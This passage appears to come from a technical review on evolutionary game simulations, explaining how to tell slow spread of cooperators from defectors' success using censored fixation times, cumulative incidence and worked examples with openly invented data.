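| Members | 200 | 100, 225 or 400 |
| Cooperators at the start | One | Not given |
| Links | Change every $g$ updates | Fixed, with one to ten time slots |
| How strategies spread | A member keeps its own or copies a neighbour's | A newcomer adopts one in proportion to its earnings |
| Selection | Weak | Payoffs count fully |
| End of a run | Takeover by either strategy | 10,000 steps |
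| Main result | Chance of eventual takeover | Takeovers by the horizon, and final shares |

Li and colleagues set no time limit on their runs, so their results do not show how many would have finished within 10,000 steps. Johnson and Smirnov's runs do not show which strategy would eventually have won.

Johnson and Smirnov concluded that cooperators were growing slowly. The final shares suggest that cooperators did well, and did better as the benefit rose. They ended up as more than three quarters of the population in 14.8% of runs when the benefit was 1, 83.3% when it was 5 and 87.3% when it was 10.

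Slow growth is a weaker explanation for the missing fixations, because they were missing even in the smallest population. A third of the runs (2,100) had 100 members and so lasted 100 generations. Even if all 17 fixations occurred in these runs, only 0.8% of the runs reached fixation. In a well-mixed population of 100, drift alone leaves a single strategy in at least 80% of runs within 100 generations, whatever the starting mix. On the lattice, cooperators took over in 84.1% of runs with 100 members. Hubs should, if anything, speed up the spread of strategies when members copy their neighbours. So something probably kept both strategies present in the scale-free runs.

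The answer depends partly on where newcomers' strategies came from. Unless cooperators started far ahead, newcomers probably copied neighbours, although the draft's wording suggests that strategies came from the whole population and that the network limited only who played whom. Cooperators also took over in 31.4% of lattice runs with a single time slot. If newcomers could have had parents anywhere, nothing in those runs would have brought cooperators together, and defectors would have been ahead on average whatever the share of cooperators.

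If they did, the scale-free networks may have consisted of separate pieces. A strategy could not spread from one piece to another, so each piece would settle on its own and the whole population could stay mixed forever. If cooperators filled many pieces and defectors filled a few, the final share of cooperators would be high, but the population would almost never reach fixation. The theorems about takeover times exclude this case by requiring every node to be reachable from every other. In Li and colleagues' model, changing links can reconnect members who are cut off for a while.

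Selection could also have preserved a few defectors on a connected network, as it does in a coexistence game. Counting the disconnected parts of each network and extending the 100-member runs would help distinguish the two explanations. If the networks were disconnected, even unlimited time might not produce many more fixations.

### Whether help for cooperators costs time

A network change that improves cooperators' odds is less useful if it makes takeover much slower. Bhaumik and Masuda (2026), in *Non-dilemmatic social dynamics promote cooperation in multilayer networks*, checked for this slowdown in a model where everyone belongs to two networks. In the first, members play the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, a new opinion competes with an established one. The new opinion has a payoff of $r$, compared with 1 for the established one. The sum of a member's payoffs from both networks affects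 how readily others copy its strategy and opinion.

A popular opinion can therefore help cooperation to spread. On a ring of ten members, selection favours cooperators if the benefit is more than 8/3 (about 2.67) times the cost. When a second ring carries an opinion with $r = 2$, the required ratio falls to 2.57, and with $r$ at about 10.8 it falls to 1.74. On very large rings the effect persists only if the first cooperator also holds the new opinion.

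*Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* (Bhaumik and Masuda, 2026), the later published version of the study, adds an analysis of which networks benefit. In networks of six members, cooperators generally did best when members had few links in the first network. The second network tended to change the required ratio most when the first had many links.

Bhaumik and Masuda recorded how long cooperators took to take over the first network, whether or not the contest between opinions had ended. On four model networks, adding the second network lengthened successful takeovers by at most about 10%, including where it made cooperation easier.

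The increase was much larger among 29 Australian seventh-graders, with academic ties as the first network and friendships as the second. Cooperators there took up to 2.8 times as long to take over. But the academic network on its own never favours cooperators, however large the benefit. It favours *spite*, which means accepting a loss to harm others. The longest delay therefore occurred where selection was not already helping cooperators, so it is poor evidence that helping them slows takeover. The model networks are better evidence that the delay is slight, but they are also small, and the delay could grow with the population.

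## How to tell slow spread from the success of defectors

The table compares the main cases so far. The growth laws for well-mixed populations come from Antal and Scheuring. The last column describes a run of 10,000 steps, or 25 generations, in a population of 400 members, half of them cooperators at the start.

| Case | Chance that a lone cooperator takes over, as $N$ grows | Fixation time in steps | After 10,000 steps |
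|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators 10% fitter | Levels off at 9% | $N \ln N$ | About 91% cooperators, who have fixed in a few per cent of runs |
| Defectors 10% fitter | Shrinks exponentially | $N \ln N$ | About 9% cooperators; defectors have fixed in a few per cent of runs |
| Equal payoffs | $1/N$ | $N^2$ | 50% cooperators on average, widely scattered; almost no fixations |
| Tit-for-tat against constant defection | Shrinks exponentially | $N \ln N$ | Cooperators have fixed in nearly every run |
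| Snowdrift game with an 80% mixture | Levels off at 67% | $\sqrt{N}\,e^{0.0138N}$ | About 79% cooperators; almost no fixations |
| Ring, cooperators 10% fitter | Levels off at 9% | $N^2$ | Barely over 50% cooperators if they began as one block; no fixations |

Five of the six rows have few fixations or none, so we can't tell them apart by counting fixations. The starting number of cooperators also matters. If the tit-for-tat runs began with one cooperator, defectors would have fixed in over 99% of them.

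Five tests can distinguish slow spread from the success of defectors, and an invented data set shows how they work. A researcher has a well-mixed simulation whose rules are too complicated to work out the payoffs on paper. She runs it 200 times at each of three population sizes, starting every run with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and stopping it after 10,000 steps.

| Members | Cooperators fixed | Defectors fixed | Unresolved |
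|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 198 | 2 | 0 |
| 225 | 135 | 0 | 65 |
| 400 | 5 | 0 | 195 |

### Count all three endings

If she published only the column for cooperators, their success would seem to fall from 99% to 2.5%. With the other two columns, she can set limits on the share of these runs that cooperators would eventually win. The lower limit counts only their fixations so far, and the upper limit adds every unresolved run. The range is 67.5% to 100% with 225 members and 2.5% to 100% with 400, so she can conclude almost nothing about who wins in the largest population.

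In Johnson and Smirnov's lattice runs, across all population sizes, cooperators fixed in 73%, defectors fixed in 8.1%, and 18.9% were unresolved. If the runs had continued, cooperators would therefore have won between 73% and about 92% of them. For populations of 400 alone, the lower limit is 55.9%. The upper limit is between 84.4% and 100%, because defectors fixed in no more than 15.6% of those runs, the share that ended with three quarters cooperators or fewer.

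Cooperators took over in 90% of the pooled lattice runs that resolved. Applying that figure to all the runs assumes that the unresolved ones would have split the same way, but they probably had less favourable payoffs.

### Times from runs that have not finished

Statisticians call an unresolved run *right-censored* because its fixation time is known only to be longer than the horizon. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

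Leaving censored cases out makes times look too short, because slow cases are the most likely to be censored. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, showed this with 1,000 simulated patients, in a set-up that censors about 31% of cases. The true median time was 25. Dropping the censored patients gave a median of 22.1, while the standard correction, the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, gave 25.1. This estimator multiplies the chances of getting through each successive interval, and calculates each chance only from the cases still under observation.

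In the invented runs, cooperators that fixed by step 10,000 took 3,300 steps on average with 100 members, 7,400 with 225 and 9,050 with 400. If every run had continued to the end, the means would have been 3,300, 9,100 and 18,400. Because of the cutoff, the time appears to grow by about a fifth between the two larger populations when it actually doubles. Johnson and Smirnov's published means probably understate the slowdown in the same way.

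The Kaplan–Meier estimator can't recover the missing times because all the censoring happens at step 10,000, and the data contain no information about later steps. With 195 of 200 runs unresolved, the researcher can say only that the median is above 10,000 steps.

Another difficulty is that a run can end with either cooperators or defectors fixing. Suppose that in 100 other runs, defectors fix in 40 by step 4,000, and cooperators then fix in 30 of the remaining 60 by step 10,000. Treating the 40 defector wins as censored gives cooperators a fixation probability of 30/60, or 50%, even though they won only 30 of the 100 runs. The estimate is too high because it treats those 40 runs as if cooperators could still win them.

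Alligon and colleagues describe the same error in research on stem cell transplants. When researchers treated death as censoring, the estimated five-year chance of relapse was 0.515. The estimate was 0.316 when they accounted for patients who have died being unable to relapse.

The appropriate measure is the *cumulative incidence*, the chance that a particular ending has happened by a given time. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, calculate it in two stages. They first find the chance that a case has escaped every kind of ending so far. They then multiply this by the chance that the ending of interest comes next, and add up the products:

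$$I_C(t) = \sum_{t_k \le t} S(t_{k-1})\,\frac{d_k}{n_k}.$$

Here $S(t_{k-1})$ is the chance that a run is still unresolved after the previous ending, $n_k$ is the number of runs still going just before time $t_k$, and $d_k$ is the number in which cooperators fix at $t_k$. In the example, 60% of runs are still unresolved after the defectors' wins, and cooperators fix in half of those, which gives 30%.

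If all runs have the same horizon, the sum is the number of cooperator fixations divided by the number of runs, so Johnson and Smirnov's 73% is already a cumulative incidence. The full calculation is useful when runs stop at different steps, for instance because some ran out of computer time. Alligon and colleagues recommend always plotting the curve for the competing ending too, which here is defector fixation. Cooperators may fix rarely only because defectors usually fix first.

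These methods assume that when a run is stopped is unrelated to how it would have continued. Stopping runs because they look hopeless for cooperators breaks this assumption, and the formula can't correct the resulting error.

### Longer runs for larger populations

The most direct test is to give larger populations more time. For 400 members, the $N \ln N$ rule gave about 52,000 steps. The researcher can continue the unresolved runs from where they stopped.

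The next table shows how many of the 200 runs with 400 members have resolved by each step. The last two columns give the numbers expected for two other games.

| Step | Invented runs | Equal payoffs | Snowdrift game, 80% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 135 | 2 | 2 |
| 30,000 | 192 | 12 | 4 |
| 40,000 | 199 | 27 | 6 |
| 52,000 | 200 | 47 | 9 |

Cooperators won all 200 invented runs. Under equal payoffs, each strategy would win about half of the resolved runs. If defectors had the advantage that cooperators seem to have here, the counts would be similar, but defectors would win.

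The test has to keep the same update rule, because a new rule can also change who wins. Johnson and Smirnov have published their code, so anyone could run the test on the lattice.

This test is decisive only if the runs finish. At 52,000 steps, about 77% of runs would still be unresolved under equal payoffs and about 95% in the snowdrift game, and a researcher with only a few runs could easily confuse slow spread with the success of defectors.

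### How far past the mean to go

A horizon equal to the mean fixation time misses many takeovers. David Hathcock and Steven Strogatz, in *Fitness dependence of the fixation-time distribution for evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, derived how widely the times vary when fitness is constant. Their results imply that when a lone newcomer with no advantage takes over a large well-mixed population, the chance that it needs more than $sN^2$ steps is

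$$3e^{-2s} - 5e^{-6s} + 7e^{-12s} - \dots$$

The mean is at $s = 1$, where 39% of the successful takeovers are still unfinished. At twice the mean, 5.5% are.

Selection narrows the distribution. With a 10% advantage and 400 members, the standard deviation is about 19 generations around a mean of 87. (The variance in the article's summary table contains the factor $(r+1)^2$. Adding the variances of the slow beginning and the slow end gives $1 + r^2$ instead, and the figure of 19 uses that.)

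On a large ring, the takeover times of a favoured newcomer are nearly normally distributed. The newcomers' block always has two ends, so its size changes about equally often throughout the takeover and the delays average out. If the newcomer has no advantage, takeover times on a ring are even more skewed than in a well-mixed population.

The next table gives rough time horizons for a lone newcomer among 400 members. The snowdrift row assumes a memoryless wait, and the other rows use Hathcock and Strogatz's distributions.

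| Case | Mean fixation time in steps | Steps needed to catch 95% of takeovers | Multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, 10% fitter | 34,800 | 49,000 | 1.4 |
| Well-mixed, equal fitness | 160,000 | 327,000 | 2.0 |
| Ring, 10% fitter | 1.6 million | 2.3 million | 1.4 |
| Ring, equal fitness | 10.7 million | 24 million | 2.2 |
| Well-mixed, snowdrift game | 940,000 | 2.8 million | 3.0 |

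A researcher who doesn't yet know which case applies should plan for at least twice the estimated mean. That estimate must also account for unfinished runs, because completed runs alone would make it too low.

Timing how long cooperators take to reach a lower share, such as 90%, requires less computation. Hathcock and Strogatz show that in a well-mixed population, stopping there removes the slow end of a favoured strategy's takeover, so the times vary less. Under drift, the times stay about as skewed as before, because much of the skew comes from random wandering. Reaching 90% is also weaker evidence than fixation, since a snowdrift population of 400 occasionally reaches that share and then falls back.

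### Start near full cooperation

Waiting for the last defectors to disappear takes up much of a run's computing time, but a researcher can study this stage with short runs. She starts with 95% cooperators, stops each run after one generation and measures the average change in the number of cooperators. In the invented simulation, 1,000 such runs, each starting with 380 cooperators in a population of 400, gain 1.7 cooperators on average, with a standard error of about 0.2. Together, these runs take as many steps as forty of the original runs.

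| Game | Mean change from 380 cooperators | Mean change from 200 cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators 10% fitter | +1.7 | +9.5 |
| Equal payoffs | 0 | 0 |
| Snowdrift game, 80% mixture | −2.1 | +23 |
| Defectors 10% fitter | −2.0 | −9.5 |

The gain of 1.7 rules out the other three games. A loss would have been harder to interpret, because the snowdrift game and a steady advantage for defectors look almost the same when 95% of the population cooperates. The two are easy to tell apart in runs that start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors.

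If cooperators increase when they make up 95% of the population, that doesn't rule out selection holding them at a higher share short of 100%. In one of Antal and Scheuring's games, for example, selection keeps the favoured strategy at 97%. The researcher could repeat the test with only a few defectors, but she would need more runs because their number changes less often.

If the number of cooperators doesn't change on average, the cause is usually drift, but the population could also be frozen, as on the chessboard where no neighbours ever meet. The number would keep fluctuating under drift but stay constant in a frozen population.

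On networks, the result depends on where the cooperators are as well as how many there are. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, measured this dependence for the prisoner's dilemma. They used networks of 1,000 members, who had four links each on average and tended to copy neighbours that earned more. At each moment they calculated every member's chance of switching strategy. They subtracted the cooperators' chances from the defectors' to get the expected change in cooperation, then averaged this over 20 million runs to get the *average gradient of selection*.

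On networks where everyone has the same number of links, randomly scattered cooperators declined at first. Once clusters formed, cooperators tended to increase when their share was below a certain level and decrease when it was above that level. Individuals were still playing a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, but the population as a whole changed as it would in a coexistence game. This happened even when the benefit of cooperation was 101 times the cost.

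A run that starts with 380 cooperators scattered at random over a lattice would measure selection before any clusters exist. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* notes that the gradient of selection depends on how cooperators are spread in the network. It would be better to take the final arrangement of a run that stopped near 95% cooperators and continue from it many times with different random numbers.

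Pinheiro and colleagues found the same kind of coexistence on lattices, so some of Johnson and Smirnov's unresolved runs may well be lasting mixtures. The comparison is loose, though, because Pinheiro and colleagues' model has no time slots and its members copy by a different rule.

A gain at 95% also doesn't show whether cooperators gain at lower shares. On scale-free networks, Pinheiro and colleagues found a threshold like that of a coordination game, which moved during a run. With a benefit five times the cost, two runs began with half the members cooperating, but one ended in full cooperation and the other in full defection.

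### See how the time grows

Comparing absorption times at several population sizes also helps distinguish the two cases, and Cremer and colleagues propose classifying games this way. Measured in generations, the absorption time grows as $\ln N$ if selection removes one strategy, as a power of $N$ if chance dominates, and exponentially with $N$ if selection preserves both strategies. Measured in steps, each time has an extra factor of $N$.

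When every run continues until absorption, the mean absorption time in the invented data grows 5.6-fold from the smallest population to the largest. This is closest to $N \ln N$ growth, which would give a factor of 5.2. Growth as $N^2$ would give a factor of 16, and the factor in the snowdrift game is 127.

How fast fixation time grows with population size doesn't show which strategy is winning, because defectors with the same advantage would take just as long to take over. The rate also depends on who can replace whom. On a ring, a favoured strategy's fixation time grows as $N^2$, which would suggest neutral drift in a well-mixed population.

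Small fitness advantages are misleading too. If defectors are only 1% fitter, the mean absorption time grows about 13-fold when the population increases from 100 to 400 members, which is not far from the 16-fold growth in the neutral case.

When a mixture is long-lasting, a researcher can't wait for every run to finish. But once the population has settled, its chance of takeover per step is constant, so the researcher can estimate this rate from runs much shorter than the mean time to takeover. Alligon and colleagues describe how to calculate such a rate for repeated medical events, such as infections, by dividing the number of events by the total time that all patients spent at risk.

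Suppose 200 snowdrift populations, each with 400 individuals, have settled by step 20,000, and a researcher follows each one until a takeover or step 120,000. If she sees 20 takeovers in a combined total of about 19 million steps, the estimated mean wait is 950,000 steps, about eight times the longest run. She should also check that takeovers are about as frequent late in the runs as early on. In a slow spread, they are rare at first and then become frequent, as in the invented runs, where 130 of the 200 takeovers fell between steps 10,000 and 20,000.

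The success of lone newcomers in small populations can also reveal a mixture. In Antal and Scheuring's random games, takeover was at least as slow as under drift whenever lone newcomers of both strategies had a better than $1/N$ chance of taking over. So if lone cooperators and lone defectors each have a better than $1/N$ chance, selection is probably maintaining both strategies. This check misses lopsided mixtures, such as the one in the snowdrift game with 80% cooperators, where a lone defector has practically no chance of taking over even a population of 100.

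### Look at every final share

After 10,000 steps, the invented runs with 400 members average 91% cooperators. The cooperator shares form a single cluster, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and only five runs are at 100%. The mean would also be 91% if cooperators had fixed in 182 runs and defectors in 18.

Snapshots taken at different times show whether the cluster is moving. Its centre is at about 76% after 5,000 steps, 91% after 10,000 and 97% after 15,000. In the snowdrift game the cluster would settle near 80% and stay there. Under drift it would spread out around 50% until runs began to accumulate at 0% and 100%.

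A mean share is most misleading when runs begin with a single newcomer. If one cooperator is 10% fitter than the 9,999 defectors around it, its line dies out within 25 generations in about 90% of runs. The surviving lines average about 120 cooperators each at that point, so the mean share over all runs is only about 0.1%. It keeps rising for well over a hundred generations and levels off at about 9%.

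Cooperators end up taking over completely in about 9% of runs and disappearing from the other 91%, and most of the losses happen while this mean is still close to zero. A graph of the mean looks like cooperators spreading slowly and then settling into a mixture with defectors, although no run settles at 9%. The median share would have shown the losses, because it is zero for almost the whole time.

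The mean number of cooperators is a good measure of the chance of takeover when nearly every run has ended in full cooperation or full defection. *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* uses the mean over 10,000 simulations to approximate this chance. This is reasonable because it studies networks with a threshold, where populations tend to reach one of those two extremes. In a snowdrift game, the same calculation would wrongly give an 80% chance of takeover for a population that remains stable at 80% cooperators.

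Even a full histogram can mislead if it mixes different games. Johnson and Smirnov's histograms of final shares separate the networks and update rules, but each combines all the population sizes, benefits and numbers of time slots. Runs at 85% could be on their way to fixation under one benefit and stuck in a mixture under another. Separate histograms would need many more than seven runs for each combination, but a few combinations at 400 organisms, with snapshots at several steps, would be enough to show whether the share of cooperators was still changing in the runs near full cooperation.
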